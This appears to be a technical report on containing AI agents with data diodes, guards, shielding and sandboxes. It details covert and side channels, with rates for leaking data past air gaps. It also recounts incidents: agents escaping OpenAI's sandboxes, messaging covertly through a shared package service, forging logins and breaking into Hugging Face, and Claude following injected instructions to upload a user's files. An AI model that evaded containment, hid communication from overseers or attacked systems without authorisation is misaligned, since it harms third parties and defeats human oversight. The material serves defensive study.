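A guard brings back part of the risk that a diode removes. The diode needs only a few optical parts to guarantee that data flows one way. The trusted computing base for the claim that only safe data crosses also includes the guard's software for reading every permitted file type, its virus scanners, its settings and the people who maintain it.

Thorough inspection can itself expose a guard to attack. Everfox, which sells cross-domain products, explains that a checker has to examine a PDF in detail, and a flaw in how it handles unusual or invalid data could let an attacker take control of the checker. Unpacking an archive file may also use up the guard's memory or disk space, so guards need limits on how much they will unpack.

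The Australian Signals Directorate's *Gateway Security Guidance Package* (2025) reports that attackers already target network-boundary devices such as routers and firewalls, which often hold sensitive information, enforce security rules and are reachable from outside. These devices lack the assurance of a cross-domain solution, but a guard is attractive to attackers for many of the same reasons. The British guidance assumes that attackers can find or obtain previously unknown flaws and combine several in one attack. According to Digital Watch, the centre cites the use of AI to discover weaknesses as one of the threats behind the revision.

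The agent is the likely attacker of a guard that inspects data leaving its zone. It writes the files the guard has to read, and it may be good at finding software flaws. If it takes over the guard, it can release any data that reaches the guard. Diodes still limit the damage if an attacker takes over a guard on the inward path, because no data can leave by that path.

Designers respond partly by keeping formats simple. A program that checks 500 small numbers can be short enough for one person to read in full, unlike one that handles every feature of a PDF. The guard can also do the complex work first and then run a much simpler check. Glasswall, which sells file-cleaning software, calls this "transform and verify" in *Boost your Hardsec deployments with turbocharged, zero-trust CDR file protection*, after an older British design pattern. Software converts the file, then a chip with circuits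 configured for the task verifies the result before it crosses.

If a malicious invoice takes over the conversion software, and the chip is the only way onward, the software can still send only records that match the simple format. It could change the amounts, but it couldn't send a virus in place of a date. Engineers can make the chip's checking circuits easier to verify by generating them from a formal grammar, an exact set of rules for the format. The British centre is phasing out the original import and export patterns in favour of new ones, although its new guidance also relies on a series of checks.

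Using several independent checks helps too. If two checks each miss one attack in 100, and their failures are unrelated, only one attack in 10,000 passes both. But if both use the same software to read PDFs, a single flaw may defeat them together. This is why the *Fundamentals* guide recommends different operating systems and software along the path in larger systems. It also recommends blocking all data when a component fails, and resetting the tools that handle complex files after each session so that an attacker can't stay in them.

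Extra stages add complexity, which the Australian guide warns makes a system harder to verify and may give attackers more to target. The guide also says that relaxing some controls can occasionally improve overall security. Owl Cyber Defense's *A Brief Note on Raise the Bar and One-Way Transfer* reports that the American requirements have led to more complex designs, with more rigorous processing but also effects on cost and performance. The Australian agency considers a complete cross-domain solution unlikely to go through its High Assurance evaluation programme, although it encourages using evaluated components such as diodes.

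The designers' reply is convincing for the list of category numbers, whose format is simple enough for hardware to check. It is much weaker for a written report or a script, because even a perfectly secure guard would have to determine whether the report was truthful and what the script would do.

### AI on classified networks

Governments want to use AI on classified networks, but public documents describe policy in much more detail than they describe working systems. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued in June, concerns the use of AI in US national security. According to Carahsoft, which sells technology to the US government, the memorandum directs agencies to buy the most advanced models from several suppliers and to set up classified AI enclaves.

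The US Information Security Oversight Office's *Responsible Use of CNSI and CUI with AI* (2026), a notice about classified and other controlled information, describes a "one-way open AI system". Such a system can take in outside information, including public web data, but doesn't use or share what users enter beyond their session or a boundary set by its administrator. An inward diode would enforce a similar policy in hardware, but software alone could meet the description.

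Australia added four AI controls to its security manual in June 2026. One of them, according to Cybernion's *ISM June 2026 changes* (2026), bars AI applications that process classified data from directly accessing external data. External data would have to reach these applications indirectly, for example through an import pipeline.

Under the September update, every agent should have its own identity and a register entry listing its owner, purpose, credentials, tools and permissions. It should have only the tools it needs, and when it acts for a user, it should have no permission that the user lacks. Central logs should record its tool use, external requests and outputs. In the Australian Signals Directorate's *Guidelines for system access* (2026), the controls for identifying, authorising and monitoring users also apply to AI agents.

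Responsibility for an agent's transfers is less clear. The same update changed "users" to "human users" in the rule that requires training before using a cross-domain solution and in the rule that holds people accountable for the data they transfer. Investigators can find an agent's owner in its register entry, but the data-transfer rules don't specify whether the owner is accountable for what the agent sends.

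## Covert and side channels through and around one-way devices

A data diode carries nothing backwards over its own fibre, and a guard inspects only what passes through it. Information can still leave an agent's zone hidden in permitted data, through return signals that designers keep for practical reasons, or around the device as radio waves, sound, light, heat or current in a power cable.

These routes can be used deliberately as covert channels or can leak data by accident as side channels. Researchers have measured many of them, but some of the highest data rates required special hardware at the sending end. An agent normally controls only the software on the computer it operates, so those rates apply only if someone has planted the hardware.

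### Hidden in permitted data

According to a DST Group review of covert channels in network traffic, messages can hide in files, images or unused packet fields, so data crossing between domains needs scrubbing. A guard that rebuilds files does much of this scrubbing. The review is mainly about timing, which scrubbing doesn't address because a receiver can still measure the gaps between packets. The review also cites an argument by Padlipsky and colleagues that a sender can still signal through an encrypted message's length, address and delay. Distance doesn't prevent timing leaks, since the timing of an output is visible wherever the output goes.

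The countermeasure is to make the timing and size of each release independent of what the agent does. In the invoice task, the zone could release the table at six o'clock every evening, padded to the same length each time. If the agent could instead choose the minute of release within an eight-hour day, that choice could convey up to log₂(480), or about 9 bits.

Click positions can carry more hidden data. With about 2 million positions on the screen, each click can encode at most 21 bits, so an agent that clicks every five seconds could send at most about 4 bits per second this way. Releasing the clicks at regular intervals would close the timing channel but not the position channel.

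Researchers are still finding new variants of covert channels. Weissenborn and Wendzel (2025) study "history covert channels", in which the sender refers to past network events instead of placing the whole message in new traffic. The sender changes less of the traffic, so the channel is harder to detect, and the message can be longer than the data embedded in the traffic. A defence that looks for unusual traffic may miss it. Limits based on counting every possible output, such as the 2,000 bits for a list of 500 categories, are more reliable because they don't depend on the sender's method.

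Permitted data can also contain an accidental leak. Schneier on Security's *Side Channels Are Common* (2024) reports research in which microphones built into ordinary PCs picked up electromagnetic leakage from the computers' calculations. The leakage survived in recordings and internet calls, even after compression, so an eavesdropper didn't have to be nearby or run any code on the computer. An operator can prevent this leak by blocking all audio from leaving the zone, which is another reason to be wary of KVM devices that carry sound.

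### Return signals kept for reliability

Secure KVM switches block return signals, such as those that control keyboard lights, with little loss of function. Acknowledgements are harder to do without because reliable delivery depends on them.

In *A Pump for Rapid, Reliable, Secure Communication*, Kang and Moskowitz (1993) explain why an acknowledgement can leak information even if its content never changes. The high side, which holds the secrets, affects how soon the acknowledgement comes back, and a program on the low side can measure the delay.

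*Experimental Results of Covert Channel Limitation in One-Way Communication Systems* (Ogurtsov, Orman and colleagues, 2017) compares alternatives to a plain one-way fibre. A filter that returns only acknowledgements makes delivery reliable but leaves a covert channel, and a buffer between the two sides still leaves a large one.

Moskowitz and Kang (1994), in *Covert Channels*, argue that many practical high-assurance systems can never eliminate covert channels, because their reliability depends on feedback. For example, a database may keep copies of a record at several secrecy levels and let a low-level user change the record only if every higher level accepts the change. Each approval or refusal then reveals something about those levels.

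Random refusals would obscure that signal, but honest users would have to keep trying. If 15 participants each refuse with probability *p*, an update takes 1/(1 − *p*)^15 attempts on average, or about 5 when *p* is 10% and about 28 when it is 20%.

### The Naval Research Laboratory's Pump

The Pump, which Stevens compared with a diode, keeps the acknowledgements and limits what their timing can reveal. It is a trusted device between the two sides, and a transfer works as follows:

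1. The low side sends a message to the Pump.
2. The Pump stores the message in a buffer, adds a random delay and sends an acknowledgement to the low side.
3. The Pump delivers the message to the high side, which acknowledges it to the Pump.
4. The Pump deletes its copy and updates a moving average of the high side's recent response times.

The average length of the random delay follows this moving average, so the low side receives acknowledgements about as fast as the high side accepts messages. Slower acknowledgements would waste capacity, and faster ones would fill the buffer. Once the buffer was full, the low side would have to wait for the high side to remove a message before adding each new one, and the high side would again control the timing directly.

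Kang and Moskowitz chose random delays with no fixed maximum. If the delays had a maximum, any longer wait could only have come from the high side and would be a clear signal. In normal use, the Pump causes almost no slowdown. A malicious program that delays its responses to signal also raises the moving average, which slows down its own later signals.

Without random delays, the worst-case leak is 1/*O* bits per second, where *O* is the fixed time in seconds for the low side to send a message and receive an acknowledgement. According to Kang and Moskowitz, random delays reduce the worst-case leak to 1/(*nO*), where *n* is the number of messages the buffer can hold. For example, if *O* is one millisecond and the buffer holds 100 messages, the worst-case leak falls from 1,000 bits per second to 10.

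The calculation assumes that the moving average covers at least *n* messages. It is less rigorous for programs that signal only by changing the average, because a full analysis of that case was too complicated and Kang and Moskowitz relied partly on judgement. *Characterizing the Efficacy of the NRL Network Pump*, a later analysis, calls the Pump a standard way to reduce covert channels and models it mathematically in certain situations.

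Ogurtsov and colleagues consider the Pump very hard to analyse and propose a "Quantized Pump" with a simpler guarantee. The low side receives exactly one bit from the high side every *T* seconds, which signals whether to raise or lower its sending rate by a fixed step. The leak can't exceed 1/*T* bits per second, or 0.1 bits per second if *T* is 10 seconds.

Increasing *T* reduces the leak but requires more memory, because the low side takes longer to learn that the high side has fallen behind. With a top speed of 1 megabyte per second, a step of 100 kilobytes per second and a *T* of 10 seconds, the paper's formula gives a maximum buffer of 55 megabytes. A version that drops the rate straight to zero needs only 10 megabytes, but the stepped version matches the throughput of an ordinary buffered link, while this one reaches only 45% of it.

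All these designs depend on trusted components that release only the permitted signal. In a history covering more than ten years of the Pump, Kang, Moskowitz and Chincheck discuss difficulties in manufacturing and certifying it.

A Pump could reliably deliver invoices to an agent in a closed zone. It couldn't support flight booking, because the agent would have to send clicks as well as acknowledgements.

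### Around the device with software alone

Any working computer gives off energy, and software can affect how much. *Mind The Gap* (Guri, 2024) surveys ways to turn these emissions into signals. Guri's group at Ben-Gurion University measured all the results below except those for memory (Zhan and colleagues), keyboards (Loughry and Umphress) and ultrasound (Hanspach and colleagues). In every case, the sending computer needed only malicious software and its ordinary components.

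| Source of the signal | Rate in bits per second | Distance or barrier | Main countermeasure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radio waves from memory chips | 300,000 | Very close | Metal enclosure |
| The same | 100,000 | Through 15 cm of concrete | Metal enclosure |
| Hard-drive activity light | Up to 4,000 | Needs a line of sight | Cover or disconnect the light |
| Power cable | 1,000 | Along the cable | Filter and added noise |
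| Radio waves from a display cable | 480 | 7 m | Shielded cable, no phones nearby |
| Keyboard light | 150 | Needs a line of sight | Cover or disconnect the light |
| Magnetic field from the processor | 40 | 1.5 m, through a metal enclosure | Distance |
| Ultrasound from a speaker | 20 | 19.7 m | Remove speakers and microphones |
| Magnetic field from the processor | 5 | 12.5 cm, through a shielding bag | Distance |

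A computer without speakers can still send data by sound. Researchers have used the noise of fans, hard drives and power supplies, and one group used an inkjet printer at up to 4 metres. Heat can carry a signal between two adjacent computers, and vibrations can carry one through a table to a phone. MIRI's defences don't cover heat or magnetic fields because these change too slowly to carry much data.

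A signal also needs a receiver. In Guri's examples, this is usually a nearby phone, an infected computer or a camera with a view of the machine. An agent can't put a receiver in the room, so it needs an accomplice or an already compromised device. Organisations that handle classified data reduce this risk by keeping computers that hold secrets well away from other equipment and banning phones near them. In a crowded data centre, however, the nearest machine may be only centimetres away.

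Most of these channels have appeared only in laboratory demonstrations. In Guri's survey, real attacks on isolated networks mostly relied on simpler methods, such as infected USB drives and insiders. The survey cites a security company's count of more than 17 hacking tools built for such networks. After one of these tools infected classified US military networks in 2008, the Department of Defense banned removable flash drives on government computers. USB ports and visitors' phones are a higher priority than fan noise for an operator with limited time.

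Running the agent in a virtual machine can make some of these channels less practical. The agent may not have direct access to the sound system or other hardware, and other virtual machines on the same computer can disturb the precise timing that radio signals need. But those virtual machines can also receive the agent's signals, since virtual machines on a shared processor can signal to each other.

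Detecting a covert signal is harder than preventing it. Guri warns that monitoring equipment raises many false alarms because other computers and screens also give off radio waves. Software on the computer can look for suspicious activity, but malware with high privileges can bypass it. Removing components such as speakers is more dependable, but legitimate users then lose sound too.

### What hidden hardware adds

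Purpose-built transmitters can be thousands of times faster. Among the results MIRI collects, Jiang and Wright used ultrasonic equipment to send 800 kilobits per second through 0.7 metres of air and 180 kilobits per second over 6 metres. Lawry and colleagues reached 17.37 megabits per second through 63.5 millimetres of steel. Household power-line modems send several megabits per second through electrical wiring, and MIRI estimates that an electrical signal through cooling water could carry hundreds of kilobits per second.

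Optical fibre is an especially good route because it is thinner than a millimetre and easy to hide. An existing fibre can also carry extra signals, for example at wavelengths that the monitoring equipment doesn't detect. One countermeasure is to convert the light to an electrical signal at the boundary and use that signal to generate new light, so no light from inside the zone gets out.

MIRI also proposes leaving air between server racks and putting vibration isolation beneath them, to interrupt sound travelling through solids. Another proposal is to let the cooling water fall through open air inside a transparent tank, which stops sound from travelling through the water and would expose a hidden cable.

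Inspectors can look for the hardware itself. If a fraction *p* of the devices contains something illicit, and an inspection always finds it, the chance that a random sample of *n* devices includes at least one is:

P = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If 5% of the devices are suspect, a random sample of 60 has a 95% chance of including at least one. Inspectors still have to recognise it, and MIRI is unsure whether inspectors or attackers have the advantage when a state hides hardware in devices during manufacturing.

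Unlike the data-centre owner in MIRI's survey, the operator of a contained agent wants the isolation to work, so hidden transmitters are a threat only if a supplier or an insider installs them. In a rushed deployment, MIRI would first address radio waves from standard components and signals in power lines. Both can carry data quickly without hidden hardware, so they are a sensible priority for containing agents too.

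### How shielding and noise limit the rate

The Shannon–Hartley theorem gives the highest rate at which a channel can reliably carry information in the presence of noise:

C = B log₂(1 + SNR)

C is the capacity in bits per second. B is the bandwidth, the width of the available frequency range in hertz. SNR is the signal-to-noise ratio, which is signal power divided by noise power. Moskowitz and Kang criticise the common use of "bandwidth" to mean capacity, since they are separate quantities in the formula.

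Engineers usually express such ratios in decibels (dB). Each 10 dB is a factor of ten, so −20 dB means the signal has a hundredth of the noise's power.

Suppose a defender wants to hold a channel with a bandwidth of 1 GHz to 1 kilobit per second. C/B must then be 1,000 divided by 1,000,000,000, or 0.000001. Solving for the ratio gives:

SNR = 2^0.000001 − 1 ≈ 0.0000007 ≈ −62 dB

The noise must therefore be about 1.4 million times as powerful as the signal. The defender can weaken the signal with shielding, strengthen the noise with a jammer, or both. If the signal starts out 1,000 times as powerful as the noise (30 dB), the theoretical capacity is about 10 gigabits per second. Reducing the signal by 92 dB would cut the capacity to 1 kilobit per second. MIRI notes that some existing enclosures built to a US government standard reduce radio signals by 100 dB between 100 MHz and 10 GHz.

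A millimetre of steel blocks radio waves at these frequencies almost completely, but a server rack needs openings for power, cooling and data cables. MIRI suggests routing each opening through a passage with at least two right-angled bends. The defender would also listen for covert signals, either by briefly switching off the jammer at unpredictable moments or by subtracting its known noise. Transmitting more loudly would then make an attacker easier to detect.

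Power cables are a harder case because a filter must let mains current through. Commercial filters typically leave a few kilohertz open. With a bandwidth of 10 kHz, the capacity is 10,000 bits per second if the signal and noise are equally strong, and about 67,000 if the signal is 100 times stronger than the noise. MIRI's example of eight server racks has 64 power cables, so the total could reach 4.3 megabits per second at the higher rate. Adding noise to the open frequencies could reduce the limit to tens of bits per second per cable.

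Magnetic fields, by contrast, can pass through a metal enclosure, but only at low frequencies, where the bandwidth B is small and capacity is therefore low.

These are theoretical limits, and real equipment carries less. MIRI based its proposed defences on three weeks of research and says that people would need to build and attack a prototype before relying on them. The formula gives a capacity above zero whenever some signal remains, so the defender has to decide how much leakage is acceptable.

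### Rate limits protect large secrets

The 70-billion-parameter model in MIRI's example takes up 70 gigabytes, or 560 billion bits. Copying it at 5 kilobits per second would take 112 million seconds, about three and a half years. A 256-bit encryption key would take a twentieth of a second at that rate, and just over four minutes at 1 bit per second.

| Rate in bits per second | 256-bit key | 3,000 characters of text | 70 GB of weights |
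|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 43 minutes | 2.8 days | 177,000 years |
| 1 | 4 minutes | 6.7 hours | 17,700 years |
| 40 | 6 seconds | 10 minutes | 444 years |
| 5,000 | 0.05 seconds | 5 seconds | 3.5 years |
| 300,000 | Under 0.001 seconds | 0.08 seconds | 22 days |

The limit has to apply to the whole zone, because ten computers that each leak 5 kilobits per second could together send the weights in just over four months.

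US evaluators once used fixed thresholds. The Orange Book, the Defense Department's criteria for evaluating trusted computers, first appeared in 1983. It described a covert channel above 100 bits per second as high, because many computer terminals ran at about that speed, and considered channels below 1 bit per second acceptable in most applications. Gligor (1993), in *A Guide to Understanding Covert Channel Analysis of Trusted Systems*, summarises the recommendations as follows:

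- Designers should eliminate channels above 0.1 bits per second where possible.
- They should reduce the remaining ones to 1 bit per second or less where possible.
- The system should be able to record the use of any channel above 0.1 bits per second.
- Designers can ignore channels below 0.1 bits per second.

Gligor found the justification for these numbers unsatisfactory and argued that the limit should depend on what the system protects. One example is a collection of up to 10,000 satellite images of crops, each about 2 million bits. A channel of 10,000 bits per second could leak about 18 images an hour, less than 0.2% of the collection. Gligor considered even this rate acceptable because the leak would have to continue for so long to do much damage that an audit would probably reveal it.

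The other example is a system that generates 64-bit encryption keys, each used for eight hours. At 0.1 bits per second, a key leaks in under 11 minutes, and the attacker can use it for most of the eight hours. Gligor suggested a limit of 0.002 bits per second, at which a key expires before all of it has leaked.

Replacing keys more often has the same effect. At 1 bit per second, a 256-bit key that expires after one minute has leaked at most 60 bits, leaving 196 for the attacker to guess. A permanent password can eventually leak in full, so an operator should keep it out of the agent's zone.

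Moskowitz and Kang show that capacity can be even more misleading for short messages, because it describes a channel's average rate over a very long time. They imagine a channel that takes one unit of time to send the first bit, two to send the second, four to send the third, and so on. Its capacity is zero, yet it delivers four bits without error in 15 units of time. A channel that delivered 100 bits immediately and then only noise would also have zero capacity, though it could already have leaked a password.

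They therefore propose a "small message criterion", which limits leaks of short secrets by their length, the time they take and how accurately they arrive. For example, a designer might specify that no program can send a 256-bit key with 90% accuracy in less than a year. This is closer to what an operator needs to know than a single capacity figure.

### Keeping information out of a computation

Most of the channels above carry information outwards. *Side-channels* (davidad, 2022), a short essay on AI safety, argues that keeping information out of a computation is much easier than keeping it in. Someone outside a computer can study it with accurate clocks, microphones and magnetic sensors, but a program that only calculates a mathematical function of fixed inputs can't measure anything. If the computer runs the program correctly, the result is the same wherever and whenever it runs, so the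 result can't depend on any other fact about the outside world.

The argument has two conditions. First, the inputs must not contain the information the developer wants to withhold. An AI that learns Go by playing against itself meets this condition, but one trained on text from the web does not. Second, the computation must be fully deterministic, with no access to a clock, a network or randomness, and it should run on error-correcting memory.

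Readers of the essay objected, among other things, that rounding errors in arithmetic can reveal how a processor works, which might help an AI guess what kind of computer it is running on. davidad replied that most of these details are natural choices for any computer designer, so they reveal little about our world in particular, but that some platform-specific values need to be filtered out.

Another reader pointed out that hardware is imperfect. Some known attacks let a confined program read data outside its sandbox, usually with the help of a timer, and an unexpected hardware flaw might serve in place of the timer. This reader also called the argument somewhat circular, because preventing all nondeterminism prevents such leaks by definition. In practice, the argument depends on whether anyone can prevent all nondeterminism on real processors.

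Random memory errors appear to be a minor problem. In the essay, davidad cites rates of 0.2 to 20 faults per billion device-hours and estimates that training GPT-3, an early large language model, took 1 to 3 million device-hours. At the highest figures, the whole training run would be expected to have 0.06 faults, and a random fault would reveal almost nothing useful. Blockchain programs already run deterministically because many computers have to reach the same result. Making AI training deterministic would take more work because many processors run at once, but davidad expects no noticeable slowdown compared with current good practice.

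The answer to the objection about hardware flaws is weaker because it depends on nobody finding an unexpected source of timing information. The argument is still strong for a simple, carefully built program, and it explains why a zone that only has to keep information out is easier to protect.

A computer-use agent meets neither condition in ordinary use. Its model has usually learned from human writing, and its screenshots bring in new information at every step. The operated computer normally has a clock and may have a microphone or camera. Guri describes a two-way covert channel that uses a security camera's infrared light, so a sensor can let data in as well as out.

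An agent that sorts a fixed batch of invoices doesn't need a live clock, a camera or a microphone, and an outward diode keeps out new data. The agent can still learn about the company and its suppliers from the invoices.

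## How one-way hardware compares with software sandboxes

A software sandbox isolates a program from the rest of the machine it runs on, as long as the sandbox's code has no exploitable flaw. A one-way link, or data diode, stops data from travelling in one direction over a single connection. An operator comparing them has to ask what each guarantee depends on and what an agent can still do when it holds.

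### What each boundary depends on

Earlier sections described all the boundaries in the table below except the confidential virtual machine. In this kind of virtual machine, the processor shields the memory from the host computer's operating system and hypervisor.

| Boundary | What has to work correctly | What it stops | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Container | The shared kernel, the container software and its settings | A program reaching other programs' files and memory on the same machine | Kernel flaws, and any network access the settings allow |
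| Virtual machine | The hypervisor, the software that imitates disks, displays and other devices, and the processor | A program reaching the host, even if it controls its own operating system | Flaws in the hypervisor or imitated devices, signals through shared hardware, and permitted network access |
| MicroVM | The same parts, with far fewer imitated devices | The same | The same, with less code to attack |
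| Confidential virtual machine | The processor's security features, its firmware and the software inside the virtual machine | The host reading or changing the virtual machine's memory | Anything the virtual machine sends out |
| KVM link with an isolator | The isolator, the capture card and the software that processes the picture | Network attacks between the model host and the operated computer | Anything a seated user could do, text on the screen, and the operated computer's own connections |
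| Data diode | A few optical parts and correct installation | All data travelling in one direction through the link | Everything in the permitted direction, everything inside the zone, and any other route |

The diode needs the fewest parts because its guarantee is the narrowest. Suppose the invoice-sorting agent shares a server with a payroll agent. An inward diode at the edge of the zone stops the invoices from leaving over that link, but it doesn't keep the invoice agent out of the payroll files. The operator needs a virtual machine or a second computer to do that.

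A confidential virtual machine protects the software inside it from the host, which is the reverse of what an ordinary sandbox does. An operator who wants to contain an agent usually trusts the host and distrusts the agent, so a confidential virtual machine is more useful for protecting the software that supervises the agent.

Ordinary virtual machines now look weaker than they did a few years ago. In *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent*, Schneier (2026) quotes a finding by the security company Trail of Bits that an off-the-shelf virtual machine can't contain an agent skilled at hacking, because the virtual machine has too much code to attack, including its display code. A computer-use agent needs a display, so its operator can't remove that code. Virtual machines on a shared processor can also signal to each other, as described in the previous section. One alternative is to give the agent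 a separate physical computer and a KVM link, which leaves no hypervisor to attack.

### Anthropic's account of its own sandboxes

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (May 2026) describes how three of these software boundaries performed in its products. When Claude runs code for users of its website, the code goes into a container with gVisor, a layer that handles many of a program's requests before they reach the host's kernel. Claude Code, a programming agent on the user's own computer, uses a process sandbox. Claude Cowork, an agent for office work, uses a full virtual machine.

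The hypervisor, gVisor and the kernel's own filter all proved dependable, but a network proxy that Anthropic had written itself failed. In a case reported by an outside researcher, a file in a Cowork user's folder contained hidden instructions and an attacker's access key for Anthropic's service. Claude followed the instructions and uploaded other files from the folder to the attacker's account. The proxy allowed this because the files were going to Anthropic's own address, which Cowork has to contact to work.

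Anthropic concluded that approving an address means approving everything a program can do there. It therefore put a second proxy inside the virtual machine that accepts only the access key issued to that session. This blocks the attack but adds more custom code to the trusted computing base.

An inward diode would have stopped the upload too, but it would also have stopped Cowork from reaching the model, which runs on Anthropic's servers. The operator would have to run the model inside the zone, which most customers of a commercial model can't do.

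In the first version of Anthropic's Cowork, the agent program ran inside the virtual machine, so users could do nothing if the virtual machine failed to start. Anthropic later moved the agent program outside, so that only the code the agent executes runs in the virtual machine. The company considers the loss of security minimal because the virtual machine still limits which files and network addresses that code can reach. The new arrangement resembles the split between a model host and an operated computer.

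Corporate customers also found that isolation kept the security software on their employees' computers from monitoring activity inside the virtual machine. Administrators can retrieve event logs afterwards, but Anthropic acknowledges that this is not the same as live monitoring. An inward diode has the same drawback on a larger scale, since no monitoring data can leave the zone.

### The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident

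In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their sandboxes and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI calls it the first known case of a group of automated agents attacking computers without authorisation. Its unusually detailed technical report shows which boundaries failed and which held.

The tests measured how well models could exploit software flaws, so OpenAI had turned some safeguards off. The tests used GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model, which was responsible for most of the activity. Each agent had its own container with a command line, a browser and a way to install software packages. The containers couldn't contact public package sites directly, so they used an internal service called Artifactory, which fetched and stored packages.

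Green's *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* (2026) describes this service as the agents' only permitted connection to the outside network. But OpenAI calls it the main way out during the incident and says some of its research workloads could also use a web cache.

The separation between agents broke down first. They all shared a login for the package service that let them write files as well as read them. In May, during training, an agent that couldn't find a file it needed left a note there asking for it. Others found the note and began leaving their own. Without having to break anything, the agents had turned the service into a message board, which in Lampson's terms is a storage channel.

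By 26 May, agents had also found a flaw in the service that let them reach the internet. An internal team saw some of this activity around then. In late June, agents gained administrator control of the service. A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, but on-call staff advised that the test could continue. On 4 July, the agents' traffic overwhelmed the service. OpenAI took it offline, rebuilt it and removed the shared login from new research workloads, then resumed cybersecurity tests on 7 July.

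Agents were back on the internet within about a day. They had also revived the message board by putting messages in folder names. On 9 July, two agents separately gained full control of the virtual machine around their containers. The second tried to connect to the internet from there, but OpenAI's network controls blocked the connection. The agent then got out through another flaw in the package service, which was allowed through those controls.

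The agents went to Hugging Face because they guessed it might have the answers to their test. Between 10 and 13 July, they combined login credentials left exposed online with flaws in Hugging Face's software. They ran commands on 41 of the workers that process the company's datasets and downloaded four private code repositories. They got from one worker to administrator-level access in several of the company's clusters (groups of computers managed together) in less than 13 hours.

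Agents also attacked OpenAI's internal systems, although OpenAI says this played no part in the Hugging Face break-in. They replaced a trusted software image in the package service's store with their own, but OpenAI found no evidence that any other workload ran it. On 19 July, agents used a flaw in the Linux kernel to take over a machine that ran the package service. Green criticises OpenAI for rebuilding the service without fixing this flaw, which had been public for weeks. In a separate test the same day, agents running a different unreleased model found a stolen login-signing key that earlier agents had left in the package service's store. They used it to forge an administrator's login to the service, then took over a cluster and obtained credentials for other internal systems.

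The agents also used those credentials to create new entry points from the internet to OpenAI's cloud network, which could have exposed some internal systems. This is a strong argument for physical boundaries, because anyone with enough control over the software that defines a network's edge can open it, but an agent can't install a missing optical fibre through software.

Impossible tasks seem to have encouraged the agents to look for a way out. Of the test's 898 tasks, 198 (22%) have never been solved by any model, yet these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. On 8 May, an agent whose task required files it could reach only over the internet made one of the early attempts to break out through the package service. Isolating an agent can therefore give it a reason to try to break out. Whether the boundary is hardware or software, an operator should remove tasks that the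 agent can't complete inside its zone.

### What OpenAI changed

On 20 July, four days after Hugging Face disclosed the break-in, OpenAI connected the two events. It stopped the test, required every workload in that research environment to run in a microVM, and initially denied those workloads outbound network access. It also blocked the agents' access to the package service and later removed the service from the environment.

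OpenAI has since begun rebuilding the environment so that one failure doesn't expose everything else:

- High-risk code must run in a sandbox based on a virtual machine.
- Two separate layers restrict its network access, one at the sandbox and one across the cluster.
- High-risk workloads may not reach the internet directly or through another system, apart from a cached service for specific needs.
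- Technical controls should stop a workload or a compromised service from changing its own network boundary.
- OpenAI isolates, restricts or replaces any shared service the agents can still reach.

The plan doesn't mention one-way links. Its most important change is to count indirect routes as internet access. The agents never had a direct connection, so a policy that banned only direct connections would have allowed the old arrangement.

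OpenAI also expanded its automated monitoring of what models write while they reason. It says the current system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The alert of 27 June shows why earlier detection may not be enough. The new procedure for handling alerts matters at least as much. Staff are now expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false.

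### Would a diode have blocked every stage?

OPSWAT, which sells data diodes, argues in Dutta's *How Data Diodes Could Have Stopped the OpenAI–Hugging Face AI Breakout* that the root cause was OpenAI enforcing its containment entirely in software. Dutta claims that a design based on diodes would have blocked the attack "at every stage", and supports this with a table of three steps: escaping the sandbox, protecting the original copy of sensitive data, and stealing data.

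The table below gives a fuller list of the incident's steps, taken from OpenAI's account. It assumes that one inward diode was the only connection between the test zone and the outside world.

| Step | Did data have to leave the zone? | Effect of an inward diode |
|---|---|---|
| Agents leave messages for each other in the package service | No | None |
| Agents take over the virtual machine around their containers | No | None |
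| Agents reach the internet through the package service | Yes | Blocks it |
| Agents break into Hugging Face | Yes | Blocks it |
| Agents replace a trusted software image with one they had stored outside | Yes | Blocks this version, but a harmful image could still arrive with approved imports |
| Agents take over a machine that runs the package service | Only to fetch code that exploits a known flaw | Makes it harder, unless the agents can write that code themselves |
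| Other agents take over an internal cluster with the stolen signing key | Not once the key was in the package service | None |

Dutta is right about the most serious consequence, the Hugging Face break-in. It took thousands of exchanges over the internet, and none could have happened if no data could leave, whatever flaws the package service had.

However, unplugging the network would have had the same effect on that step. Dutta's design relies on what the article calls a "fully islanded environment", with no physical path out, and this isolation provides most of the protection. The diode adds a safer way to supply that environment, because approved packages can arrive continuously without anyone carrying them in on a drive and without opening a return path. That is an advantage over an air gap, but a much smaller one than blocking every stage of the attack.

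An inward diode would also change how the package service works. Artifactory fetched packages when agents requested them, but requests can't leave through an inward diode. Staff would have to choose the packages in advance and send them in.

Inside the island, the agents would still share a package service. They could leave messages in it, take it over and attack the machines it runs on, as they did at OpenAI. Dutta's table doesn't cover movement within the zone. A diode can limit such movement only between parts of the zone that never need to reply to each other, so it can't limit movement between the containers and the package service, which need to exchange replies.

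Imported packages are another weakness, because a package containing malicious code would cross the diode like any other. OPSWAT offers a product that scans and rebuilds files before they cross, as a guard does. As with scripts, rebuilding does little to protect against a malicious software package, because almost all of the package is active content.

The two other steps in Dutta's table concern sensitive data. Dutta recommends keeping the original in a protected zone and sending the AI only approved copies, which would protect the original from tampering. But the test answers that OpenAI's agents wanted were on Hugging Face's servers. Hugging Face would have needed its own diode to protect them this way, but its service has to accept files from the public and return results. To prevent theft, Dutta proposes letting only inspected data leave. The inspection would provide that protection,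 since a diode passes anything its sender transmits.

A hardware boundary would also be difficult to install because part of the environment ran on a commercial cloud service. A customer can change network settings there but generally can't install its own optical cable, so it would need the provider's cooperation or a separate building.

### Other routes that a sandbox left open

Several other incidents in 2026 had different causes. The security company Irregular was running tests for OpenAI that were supposed to be offline. A configuration mistake let the models reach the internet, according to an OpenAI statement quoted by Willison, a programmer who blogs about AI. Having no network cable would probably have prevented this, because it is much easier to see that a cable is absent than to confirm that every network setting is correct.

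*Incident Report*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) in August 2026, describes a cybersecurity challenge that the institute ran 122 times with several models, deliberately giving the agents internet access. In 10 of those runs, an agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. The agents did not have to breach a boundary to do this, because there was none between them and their targets. A diode would have helped only if the institute had been willing to run the test offline.

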